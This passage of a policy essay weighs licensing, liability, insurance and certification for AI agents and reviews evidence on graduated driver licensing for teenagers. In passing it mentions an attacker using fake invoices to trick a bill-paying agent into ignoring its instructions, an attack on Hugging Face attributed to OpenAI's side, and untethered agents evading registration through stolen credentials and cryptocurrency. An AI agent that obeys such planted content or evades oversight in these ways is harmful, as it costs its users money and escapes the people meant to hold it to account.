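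However, even providing information may require authorization. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists financial advice, financial promotions and some information services among the activities that may need it, along with payments and arranging credit. A firm that already has permission and its senior managers remain responsible for its AI, whether the firm built or bought the system. The regulator expects such firms to understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks this creates, and which controls would work both in real time and under stress.

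The authority had tried persuasion first. Eight days earlier it had joined the UK's competition, communications and data protection regulators in an open letter about personal AI agents such as Meta's Muse. The regulators complained that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The four had already pointed out in October that existing law applies to agents.

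California officials have taken a similar position. In November 2026 Rohit Chopra, who heads the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said that license requirements in fields such as medicine and banking still apply when a business uses AI. "There is no AI exception," he said, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026), which cited Reuters. The agency was considering going to court, but he named no company.

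This approach, activity-based licensing, needs no definition of AI, so the legislature avoids the arguments over thresholds that complicated developer licenses. Regulators can also use it now. The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks.

The same principle has very different effects in payments and medicine, though. A company can hold a payments license, so a UK startup can apply for one if its agent's activities require it. US medical licenses go to people, so an agent cannot get one, and "no AI exception" would come close to prohibiting unsupervised medical practice by AI until a state creates a new kind of permission. Bressman, Bergman and their colleagues have proposed ways to create one.

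Another limit of a payments license is that the capital and insurance it requires, which protect customers after a mistake, are poor evidence of how often the agent will misread a bill. The license also doesn't specify an AI system or a level of autonomy. A careful regulator could ask about both, and Albu reports that the authority will keep assessing services delivered through agents, including how they change. The authority has not said what error rate would be too high.

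### Certificates and staged approval

Research proposals come closer to licensing the system itself. The deployment authorization and the autonomy certificate from Section 1 would both be specific enough for an inspector to check. But both give little guidance on what level of performance is good enough, which a licensing authority would have to decide every day.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would limit a more abstract property, a system's agency, which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide agency into how rigidly the system holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how long it keeps pursuing a goal. A regulator could then set different limits for different domains. An agent that schedules meetings, for example, might be allowed to persist through obstacles that would require an agent handling money to stop and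 ask. The proposal depends on measuring these traits inside the model, and a regulator would find those measurements much harder to defend in court than a count of wrong payments.

*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) proposed approving driverless cars in stages, much as regulators approve drugs. A developer would begin with simulation, the counterpart of laboratory studies, then move to closely monitored driving in limited conditions, and expand as evidence accumulated. Monitoring would continue after approval. The comparison is useful because regulators approve a drug for a stated use, and a car's safe performance on dry suburban streets is little evidence that it can drive safely in snow.

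The analogy to drug approval fails in one important respect, because software may change every month, whereas a pill that passes its trials has the same ingredients five years later.

### Licensing an ability

Deployment licenses work poorly when a dangerous ability can appear in any deployment. Finding a security hole in a program is the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, and any general-purpose coding agent may be able to do it. An authority that licensed "security testing" as a task would miss an attacker who called the work debugging, but a capability license would cover the ability under either name.

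AI companies already run private versions of this kind of licensing. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for using its models on security work that ordinary safeguards might block. Individuals could verify their identity to get access, and companies could request it for whole teams. Users still had to obey rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. That April, Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It withheld the model from the general public and gave access through Project Glasswing to selected organizations that build or maintain important software.

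These programs show that selective access can work, at least for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. The developer can see what an approved user does and cut that user off within minutes, faster than any licensing board could. The weak point is verifying who the user is. A capability license would need a better identity check than Anthropic had in June, when export controls aimed at foreign nationals led it to cut off everyone.

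The programs are not licenses, since someone rejected by one company may lawfully go to another. The companies can also rewrite their terms with every new model. A public license could require every company to refuse a user who had abused any one company's model, and could give a rejected security researcher reasons and an appeal. It would also set a single official standard for who counts as a legitimate defender, and a hobbyist who finds serious flaws but has no employer or degree might have trouble meeting it. Neither the company nor the authority could cut off access to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

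### The designs side by side

| Design | What gets permission | What earns it | What happens when the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system, for listed clinical functions | Examinations and a supervised pilot | Yearly retesting, and patches if the board requires them |
| Bergman and colleagues | An AI system, for a defined scope in one setting | Exam scores at or above the human median, then reviewed cases | Monitoring, and renewal every one or two years |
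| AMA framework | One clinical function | Evidence of performance | The system must keep performing well |
| UK financial authorization | A firm, for a financial activity | Capital, insurance and adequate controls | The firm checks whether new functions need permission |
| Autonomy certificate | One agent, up to a set level of autonomy | An evaluation of how independently it acts | The certificate lapses |
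| London and Danks | A driverless system, for certain conditions | Simulation, then monitored driving | Evidence has to come before wider use |
| Restricted-access programs | A user, for one ability | Proof of identity and purpose | The company sets new terms |

The designs vary most in the last column. They broadly share the principle that permission should depend on performance, but they differ greatly on what a developer should do when it has a better model ready.

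### When several firms build one agent

Licensing a deployment requires deciding which company should apply. The laboratory knows the model but may not know that a startup is using it in an agent that pays people's rent. The startup knows the agent, but only the budgeting service knows the customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons finds it unclear whether liability for an agent's payment in the UK falls on the consumer, the AI developer, the payment company or the merchant.

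The UK regulator's approach suggests a workable rule that the firm carrying on an activity should answer for everything it uses. Customers then have one company to complain to, and that company has a strong motive to choose its suppliers carefully. But it must also vouch for things it cannot inspect. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* notes that AI models draw on outside inputs that the regulated firm did not create. A small budgeting service could not realistically examine a frontier model or persuade a very large laboratory to share its files.

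Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem. A company that supplies an ingredient can file confidential details directly with the FDA, and the drug maker can refer to the file in its application without reading it. A laboratory could do the same with its safety tests. The startup would then submit evidence about the finished agent, and the budgeting service would show that it can monitor payments and handle complaints. One of the three would still have to hold the license. The best candidate is whoever can stop the agent and compensate the customer, which in this example is the budgeting service.

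This arrangement would work less well when no business stands between the laboratory and the user. If the household gave a general-purpose assistant its bank password and told it to handle the bills, there would be no budgeting service to license. The laboratory would also be the operator, perhaps without having planned to offer payments.

### When the model changes

An update can make an agent better at most bills and worse at a few. TLT points out that AI models update continuously instead of on a fixed release schedule, so an update may come without warning. An authority then has to decide how much of the evidence from before the update still counts.

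The autonomy certificate follows the strict rule and lapses with any update. This might be tolerable for the bill-paying agent, because the startup could replay 3,000 old bills overnight. In medicine it could make the license almost unattainable. A clinic with 20 suitable patients a day would need 150 working days, about seven months, to collect 3,000 supervised cases. If the developer changed the model every three months, the agent would never finish its residency. The strict rule would also penalize developers for making repairs. Bressman and colleagues want the board to be able to order a patch, but under this rule installing the patch would end the license.

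Yearly retesting is too infrequent, because a model that changed in February could treat patients until the following January based on tests that an earlier version had passed.

The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan in advance that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Changes within the approved plan then need no new application. Under a similar plan, the startup might commit to testing each new version on its old bills and on new ones that the developer has never seen, and to deploying it only if it made no more mistakes than the old version. With a graduated license, the agent could also drop back one stage after a large change, so that the household approved unusual payments again for a month while everyday bills went through as before. This would be less convenient for the customer,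 but it would continue to provide evidence about the version in use.

Any such scheme depends on the license holder knowing when the model has changed. A laboratory can alter a model while keeping its name, so the license would have to require either a fixed version or notice of changes from the supplier.

The product may also expand while the model stays the same. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it under regulation. A rule about activities handles this rather well, because arranging a loan is recognizable even if nobody announces an update. Personal context is harder to handle, because an assistant that has read three years of a customer's bank statements may give that customer something very like financial advice, while the same software gives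 the next customer only general information. Stan reports that the UK regulator thinks this context makes the legal questions more difficult.

### Holding a general agent to a narrow job

Licensing an agent for one task does little if the agent can still do many others. The simplest way to restrict it is to give it instructions, but the model may misread them, and an attacker may persuade it to ignore them. Limiting what the agent can access is safer. If the bank accepts payments from the agent only to six known payees and only up to $300 each, the agent cannot send $5,000 to a stranger, even if an attacker uses a fake invoice to trick it into trying.

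The UK regulator's advice to consumers describes two such arrangements, according to Business Quarter: approving each transaction, or letting the agent act within preset limits. Approval gives more control at first, but it may become a formality because people tend to tap "yes" without reading after many routine payments. Preset limits don't depend on the user's attention, but they only cap the size of a mistake and don't prevent it. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month. If the agent spends £90 on something useless, it is hard to say whether the payment was unauthorized, because the user didn't approve any particular purchase.

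Whoever receives the payment also needs to know the agent's limits. Albu reports that the regulator wants financial firms to work out how they will recognize a customer's agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. A license could make this easier if its terms were machine-readable, because the bank could then refuse a payment outside the agent's scope without judging whether the payment was wise.

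Medicine has fewer such barriers. A pharmacy can reject a prescription from an agent that has no authority to prescribe, so that limit would hold. But an agent permitted only to take histories works by talking, and nothing outside the agent prevents it from telling a patient that their chest pain is probably indigestion. Bergman expects a licensed agent to hand over any case that looks serious or falls outside its scope. The agent would have to recognize such a case first, and it would not hand over a heart attack that it had mistaken for indigestion.

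Deployment licenses therefore look most practical for actions that must pass through somebody else's system, such as a payment, a prescription or a change to a land register. For advice, the authority would have to rely much more on testing beforehand and reading the records afterward.

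## The case against licensing AI at all

Some critics would license neither AI developers nor the jobs that AI agents do. They would let people build and use AI without permission, make whoever causes harm pay for it, and give customers enough information to choose well. They argue that licenses keep out competitors and add little safety beyond what lighter rules could provide.

### Friedman's ranking

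In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman ranked three kinds of control over an occupation by how much justification each needs. Registration needs the least. If taxi drivers must register and display a number, a passenger robbed by a driver can identify him by the number. Certification is harder to justify because private businesses can usually provide it, as department stores do when they vouch for the goods they sell and laboratories do when they test industrial products. Licensing needs the most justification because it stops a willing customer from hiring a willing seller.

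The main argument for licensing that Friedman took seriously was harm to third parties. He considered it a matter between physician and patient when an incompetent physician harms only the patient, but a physician whose mistake starts an epidemic also harms people who never chose that physician. Friedman rejected the more common argument that customers know too little to choose for themselves, because the government can tell people who is competent and let them decide.

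Certification also lets customers legally hire practitioners without the credential, which licensing does not. If certified practitioners make the certificate too hard to get, their prices rise and customers switch to uncertified ones. Friedman concluded that even physicians should not need a license, as long as they remained legally and financially responsible for fraud and negligence.

By this reasoning, an agent that pays household bills needs a certificate at most, since its mistakes mainly harm the household that chose it. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers is more like the physician who starts an epidemic. Friedman's exception therefore leaves room for licensing some dangerous abilities, although he insisted that a possible justification was not enough and that the benefits had to outweigh the drawbacks. His confidence in informed customers may also be too high for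 AI, because the Mills review found that few people know they lack the usual routes to redress when a chatbot gives them financial advice.

### The objections applied to AI

In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied in AI as Normal Technology with *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centers, including smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would delay the spread of any given level of ability by a few years at most.

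They also expected a license to concentrate the industry, so that more applications would share one model's security flaws. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software might also find that every other employer uses it.

These two objections partly conflict, because a license that nobody could enforce would do little to concentrate the industry. Both could be true if honest startups obeyed the law and criminals didn't, which would be the worst outcome. A delay of a few years might also be worthwhile if defenders used it to fix vulnerable software.

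In a Brookings essay, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), based his objection to Altman's licensing proposal on his experience there. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. Broadcast licenses were originally supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but Wheeler says the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed. He prefers standards for a product's effects. For example, the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet FCC criteria because it emitted a weak radio signal, but the agency did not tell the manufacturer how to design it.

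The comparison with broadcasting is imperfect. A broadcast license necessarily excludes others because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place. No similar constraint forces a government to limit the number of licensed bill-paying agents, though existing license holders might lobby for a limit.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules attached to a model or a system assume that its risk stays fairly constant after approval. An agent can become more dangerous when somebody gives it a new tool, and the company that makes the tool may fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. They suggest paying more attention to the agent's surroundings and to the contract, tort and financial law that already governs those surroundings. Although they are criticizing the AI Act rather than licensing in general, their criticism applies strongly to a model license. It applies less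 to a deployment license that lists the agent's tools and setting.

A deployment license would still need capable examiners. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 and paid $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles. METR, a private group that evaluates AI, paid its research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. If the regulator knows much less than the company, its approval may mean little. Lighter rules need competent officials too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2024) examines the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI, and urges caution about all heavy regulation that does not match the harm it is meant to prevent.

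### What the alternatives would do

Suppose a thief uses fake invoices to trick the bill-paying agent, and it sends the thief $1,500 in rent from each of 2,000 households. The total loss is $3 million.

**Liability.** The households sue the budgeting service. Under a negligence rule, they must show that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by letting the agent pay new accounts without checking them. Under strict liability, they only have to show that its agent caused the loss. The prospect of paying $3 million gave the service a reason to be careful beforehand.

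In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favor liability, because a company tends to understand its own product and courts need to act only when something goes wrong. The possibilities that the injurer couldn't pay or that no one would sue favor regulation.

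Governments can already use liability against AI developers. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

Under compulsory insurance, the service must buy a policy before it operates, and the insurer pays the households. The insurer can inspect the agent, require a delay before payments to new accounts, or charge a careless service more. But insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

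Under voluntary certification, an independent body tests agents with fake invoices and gives a seal to those that do well. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would give companies certified by a recognized body a rebuttable presumption of compliance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A certified company would count as obeying the law unless someone proved otherwise. More companies would then want the certificate, but a victim might have a harder time winning against a company that a lenient certifier had approved.

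Under **registration with a bond**, the households look up the agent's identifier, find the company responsible and claim against money that the company set aside or a surety company guaranteed. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes the tiered scheme from Section 1, in which the top tier also requires a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. Companies would register voluntarily in return for legal protections, including limited liability. Werbach expects the records to give insurers the information they need to sell policies.

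Limited liability could attract companies to the scheme, but victims would bear any losses above the bond unless a court held the owners responsible. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) makes a related proposal for a new type of corporation that humans own and AI systems run. The corporation's assets would be listed under its own name so that courts could seize them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, also propose a legal entity for agents.

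All four tools could work reasonably well for the stolen rent, because the loss is modest, money can replace it, and the victims are customers who can take their business elsewhere.

### When the company cannot pay

Liability gives much weaker incentives when the harm is larger than the company. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is

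1% × $5 billion = $50 million,

but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is

1% × $10 million = $100,000.

The company therefore faces one five-hundredth of the cost it imposes on others. If the agent would earn the company $2 million, the company has a financial reason to go ahead even though the expected harm is 25 times as large.

The same gap affects precautions. A company that cares only about money chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *y* is the company's assets and *h* is the harm. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. If spending $1 million would halve the risk, it would prevent $25 million in expected harm to society but save the company only $50,000, so the company would not spend the money.

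A negligence rule helps slightly, because a company that takes proper care avoids all liability. It would save the whole $100,000, but that is only a tenth of what the precaution costs.

The other financial tools raise the amount at stake. The table assumes strict liability and an insurer that sets premiums equal to its expected payouts.

| Rule | What the company saves by halving the risk | Does it spend the $1 million? |
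|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $50,000 | No |
| At least $100 million in assets or a cash bond | $500,000 | No |
| $500 million of insurance, and the insurer can check precautions | About $2.5 million, mostly from a lower premium | Yes |
| $500 million of insurance, and the insurer cannot check | $25,000 | No |

The last row is worse than liability alone because the premium is $5 million whether or not the company takes the precaution, and after paying it the company has only $5 million left to lose. Shavell identified this effect in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) and concluded that a minimum asset requirement may be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care. In this example, a bond would have to be at least $200 million to make the precaution worthwhile.

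But a $5 billion bond would exclude a company that could afford the $50 million of expected harm but not the full loss. Full insurance would screen companies better, because its fair premium would be $50 million, which investors might provide if they expected the agent to earn more than that.

A company probably could not buy such a policy today. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insuring AI agents, predicts that coverage in the billions of dollars will be possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests special arrangements such as government support. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the report estimates that one AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, writes that more than 90% of insurers'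 exposure to agents may be in policies not designed for agents. The 2026 report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents and so would benefit from a larger market. But Ross (2026) also reported in February that traditional insurers were backing away from AI risks.

Trout, who works for the same company, would create the missing market by law. A few major developers would have to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a specialized insurer they jointly owned. Insuring themselves through a subsidiary would not count. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), took nuclear power as its model. Only developers would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap well above what a developer could pay alone. The cap would make insurance easier to obtain, but somebody else would have to pay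 for losses above it.

Compulsory insurance also comes close to licensing. If a company needs a policy to operate and every insurer refuses to sell it one, the effect is the same as denying it a license. With Trout's single specialized insurer, one refusal would be enough. An opponent of licenses who accepts this arrangement has mostly changed who grants permission. But an insurer loses its own money if it approves a careless company, while a public official usually does not.

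### When the cause is unclear or the harm is permanent

Even when a defendant can pay, victims will struggle to recover their losses if they cannot show what caused them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent's mistake may result from the interaction of a model, outside tools and the setting, and that different companies may hold the relevant records. Registration with a bond helps victims find the agent's operator, but it doesn't show whether the operator, the startup or the laboratory made the mistake. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to show who made the mistake to recover from the operator, which could then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

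Liability works less well when losses are small. If an agent's errors cost a million households $100 each, most will not sue individually, and many may never notice. Group lawsuits or fines could help if someone detects the pattern. Insurance would have little effect, because insurers pay only when someone makes a claim.

Some agents may also have no owner who can be sued. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, contrasts the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI was an obvious company to sue, with cases in which people can identify only the agent. The economist Broughel objects that such an agent could avoid registration and capital rules by using private hardware, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency. It could avoid a licensing rule in the same way, so the objection does not favor a license over a bond.

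Liability also works less well when harm is permanent, because no payment can bring back a patient who died. The prospect of paying may still make a company more careful, but it cannot stop one that has misjudged the danger. An insurer or certifier might catch the error before anyone is hurt, although a careless company can skip voluntary certification. A license requirement makes the review mandatory, but this helps only if the examiner can recognize the danger.

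Even a well-run license would leave part of the problem unsolved, because a company that follows safety rules still does not pay for the harm it is likely to cause (Shavell 1986). In the example, an authority could make the company take the $1 million precaution, but $25 million of expected harm would remain. If the agent earned only $3 million, society would be better off without it, yet the company would still want to run it. Shavell (1983) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may avoid being sued or be unable to pay.

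### Facts that would favor a license

The case for licensing is strongest when an activity could do more harm to third parties than the company and its insurer could ever pay for. Even then, the authority must be able to tell careful applicants from careless ones before the harm happens. If an insurer can do this equally well and is willing to sell enough coverage, compulsory insurance would achieve much of the same result and would also charge the company for the remaining risk.

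For household bills, these facts mostly favor liability, modest compulsory insurance and a certificate that customers understand. Evidence that agents make many small errors customers don't notice, or that customers ignore certificates, would strengthen the case for a license.

The case against licensing is weaker for an AI agent that treats patients, because its mistakes can be permanent and patients cannot easily judge its competence. But most errors would harm one person at a time, and an insurer could probably cover them. A license would be more useful here if supervised trials revealed dangers that insurers and hospitals would otherwise miss.

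An agent that can break into computer systems meets more of the conditions for licensing, since its victims are strangers, the losses could be enormous and the attacker may be hard to trace. A capability license would still depend on whether the authority could recognize legitimate users and detect unlicensed use. The reason to require permission is strongest for the most powerful models, because of the harm they could do, but those are also the models for which it is least clear what an examiner could test before granting it.

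## What graduated driver licensing did to teenage crashes

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) has reduced crashes among 16-year-olds in almost every place where researchers have studied it. Its effect on teenagers as a whole is less clear, because fatal crashes may have risen among 18-year-olds, who are old enough to escape the restrictions. Most of the benefit seems to come from teenagers driving less rather than driving better. This matters for AI because the case for a graduated license often assumes that an agent doing easy work well is getting ready for harder work.

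### Fewer crashes at 16

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, reviewed 34 studies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Australia for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The programs varied too much to combine the results into one estimate. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in crashes per head of population was 11% in the first year and 15.5% in later years, after adjustment for the trend among older drivers. (The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the first-year figure, but its results section gives it as the figure for later years.) The later reductions ranged from 8% to 27%. For crashes that injured someone, the median fall was 21%, with a range of 2% to 46%.

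The adjustment works like the difference-in-differences estimate in Section 1, except that the comparison group is older drivers in the same place instead of teenagers in another state. In a 2000 study by Mayhew, crashes per 10,000 16-year-olds fell 34% after GDL began, from 387 to 256. The rate for people aged 25 and over fell 13%, from 238 to 207, so the reviewers credited GDL with the remaining 21 percentage points. This method gives the wrong answer if something else changed for teenagers alone. For example, many US states adopted very low alcohol limits for drivers under 21 around the same time as GDL, and a simple comparison with older drivers would count any benefit from those limits as a benefit of GDL.

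Russell and colleagues found the results consistent but the study designs weak. Every study compared whole populations, often with little information on how strictly police enforced the rules. Five had no comparison group, and 16 used no statistical model to adjust for several factors at once. Teenagers also often rushed to get a license just before a program began, which left fewer new drivers just afterward. In a short study, this lull could look like a lasting improvement.

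Four studies calculated crashes both per teenager and per licensed teenager. The reduction was consistently smaller per licensed teenager, so part of the benefit came from having fewer 16-year-olds with licenses. Reductions were also smaller when a study included older teenagers. For all teenagers, the median adjusted fall in crashes per teenager was 5.5% in the first year and 9.5% later.

NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) describes three studies that found 8% to 14% fewer fatal crashes among drivers aged 16 and 17. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and estimated a 19% reduction in road accidents, but rated the quality of the evidence as low.

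### A gain at 16 and a loss at 18

Most of this research concentrated on the youngest drivers, so it provided little evidence about what happened once the restrictions ended. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) covered all four ages, using quarterly counts of fatal crashes in every US state and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. It compared quarters in which a state had a strong program, meaning limits on both night driving and passengers, with quarters in which it had none of the main elements of GDL. The model adjusted for factors including other road laws, unemployment, fuel use and adult crash rates.

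Under strong programs, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower among 16-year-olds and 12% higher among 18-year-olds. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (Masten, 2011), the dissertation behind the article, converts such ratios into numbers of drivers involved in fatal crashes. The table shows both the ratios and the numbers of drivers.

| Age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Ratio under strong GDL | Change per 100,000 | Masten's estimate for the US, 1996–2007 |
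|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 | −7.3 | −775 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 | −3.3 | −344 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 | +5.5 | +556 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 | +2.2 | +236 |
| Sum | 155.3 | | −2.9 | −327 |

The change per 100,000 is the crash rate multiplied by the ratio minus one. At 16 it is

28.2 × (0.74 − 1) = −7.3,

and at 18 it is

46.2 × (1.12 − 1) = +5.5.

These figures are approximate because the rates are averages that include some years with GDL.

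A group of 100,000 teenagers who lived under a strong program from their 16th birthday to their 20th would have about 10.6 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 17 than without it, but about 7.7 more at 18 and 19. The increase at the older ages cancels roughly 70% of the earlier gain, leaving a net reduction of about three crashes out of 155, or 2%. The 26% reduction among 16-year-olds has little effect on the total because 16-year-olds, many of whom don't drive, are in relatively few fatal crashes per person.

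Masten and colleagues estimated a single ratio of 0.97 for all ages from 16 to 19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall in fatal crashes to a 3% rise. Only the changes at 16 and 18 were statistically reliable on their own. If we count just those two, Masten's figures still give a net saving of 219.

Weaker programs, which limited night driving or passengers but not both, did worse. Masten estimates that they prevented 541 involvements at 16 and 108 at 17, but added 526 at 18. With a small reduction at 19, the net reduction was 143. In UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011), Masten's co-author Foss considered strong programs better for teenagers overall. They prevented many more crashes at 16 than weak ones did, without a matching increase at 18. Marshall,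 the other co-author, said that GDL programs work. Neither thought the result at 18 was a reason to abandon GDL.

### Why 18-year-olds might crash more

One explanation is that some teenagers avoid GDL by waiting until they are 18. The public radio station KBIA reported that an 18-year-old could often get a license within weeks, with no driver's education and no limits on driving at night or carrying passengers. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014), about a third of new young drivers do not get a license before 18. They start driving with no more experience than a 16-year-old beginner, but without the GDL restrictions.

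Drivers who go through GDL may also be less prepared at 18. A driver who has rarely driven at night or with friends in the car may start doing both as soon as the limits end. Or something unrelated to GDL may have caused the increase by making roads more dangerous for 18-year-olds in the states and years with strong programs.

The two explanations support opposite reforms. If teenagers are delaying getting a license until the rules no longer apply to them, a state should extend the rules to older beginners, as New Jersey does. If the restrictions deprive teenagers of practice, the state should loosen the restrictions earlier, perhaps by phasing in night driving. Masten and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had statewide crash rates but no record of when each driver got a license.

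Public Health Post's *Get Behind the Wheel* offers some support for the first explanation. Drivers licensed at 16, after required training, had a crash rate 19% lower than those first licensed at 18, and drivers licensed at 17 had a rate 6% lower. But families choose when a teenager learns to drive, and those who can pay for early lessons may also have safer cars and live near safer roads.

The increase at 18 may also be smaller than it first appeared. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) combined 14 studies for the US government's road safety agency. Crashes were 16% lower among 16-year-olds and 11% lower among 17-year-olds, with no statistically reliable change at 18 or 19. This result is more favorable to GDL than the 2011 one, and Masten worked on both. However, the analysis combines fatal crashes with milder ones, and it could have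 missed a modest increase among older teenagers. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* also mentions a study by Fell and others that found higher fatal crash rates at 18 under strong programs.

I consider the reduction at 16 well established and the size of the offset unknown. Data from Northern Ireland could help, but it planned to start GDL in October 2026, too recently for useful crash results. *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health* is a qualitative study done to prepare for the evaluation of that program. If the evaluators record when each driver got a license and how far each one drives, they could distinguish teenagers who waited to get a license from those who lacked practice. They would need to follow both groups well past the end of the restrictions.

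### Which limits matter

In *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010) compared laws of different strengths using fatal crashes from 1996 to 2007. They used drivers aged 30 to 59 to adjust for anything that affected all drivers in a state. Laws that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated "good" were associated with a 30% lower fatal crash rate at ages 15 to 17 than laws it rated "poor", and "fair" laws with an 11% lower rate.

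They also estimated the effects of individual rules. Limits on night driving were associated with 9% fewer fatal crashes if they started at 1 a.m. and 20% fewer if they started at 8 p.m. Masten's dissertation also estimated the effects of individual rules, for 16-year-olds, and its results only partly agree with these.

| Rule | McCartt and colleagues: fatal crash rate at 15–17 | Masten: fatal crash rate at 16 |
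|---|---|---|
| No driving alone after 10 p.m. | 16% lower | 19% lower (10 p.m. or earlier) |
| No driving alone after midnight | 12% lower | No reliable change |
| No teenage passengers | 21% lower | No reliable change |
| At most one teenage passenger | 7% lower | 20% lower |
| Later start to driving alone | 13% lower with a delay of one year | 23% lower with a start at 16½ to 17 |

The results for passenger limits are almost reversed. McCartt and colleagues found that banning all teenage passengers worked three times as well as allowing one, while Masten found a clear benefit only for the one-passenger rule. States usually adopt several rules together, so it is hard to separate their effects. The 2015 meta-analysis tried to do so and could not. It also cites a study by Vanlaar and others that attributed an 88% reduction in relative fatal crash risk at age 16 to passenger limits, a figure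 it describes as surprisingly large.

The results for supervised practice are more discouraging. Masten found that holding a learner's permit for 9 to 12 months was associated with a 26% lower fatal crash rate at 16. But requiring supervised hours had no measurable benefit, whether the requirement was 20 hours or 60, and states that required 40 hours had a 14% higher rate. I doubt that practice made these teenagers worse drivers, because Masten estimated 26 such effects for 16-year-olds, and at the usual 5% significance level, one or two would appear significant by chance. Parents may also have certified hours that their children never drove. Even so, these results give little support to the 70 hours that Weast describes as best practice.

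The best rule also depends on which ages a study includes. Among 16-year-olds, Masten found the clearest benefit from night driving limits that began at 10 p.m. or earlier. Across ages 16 to 19, a limit starting at 11 p.m. was associated with the largest net reduction in crashes. McCartt and colleagues included no drivers older than 17, so their preference for the earliest and strictest limits does not account for any increase in crashes at older ages.

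### What a license adds in miles and deaths

A staged license could reduce crashes by keeping new drivers off the road, teaching them under supervision, or making them wait until they are older and less impulsive. Researchers have had trouble separating these effects because a program usually does all three.

Huh and Reif (2021), in *Teenage Driving, Mortality, and Risky Behaviors*, largely isolated the effect of exposure by comparing teenagers just below and just above the minimum age for driving unsupervised, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups are almost equally mature, but only the older one may drive alone. In states with GDL, they used the minimum age for an intermediate license.

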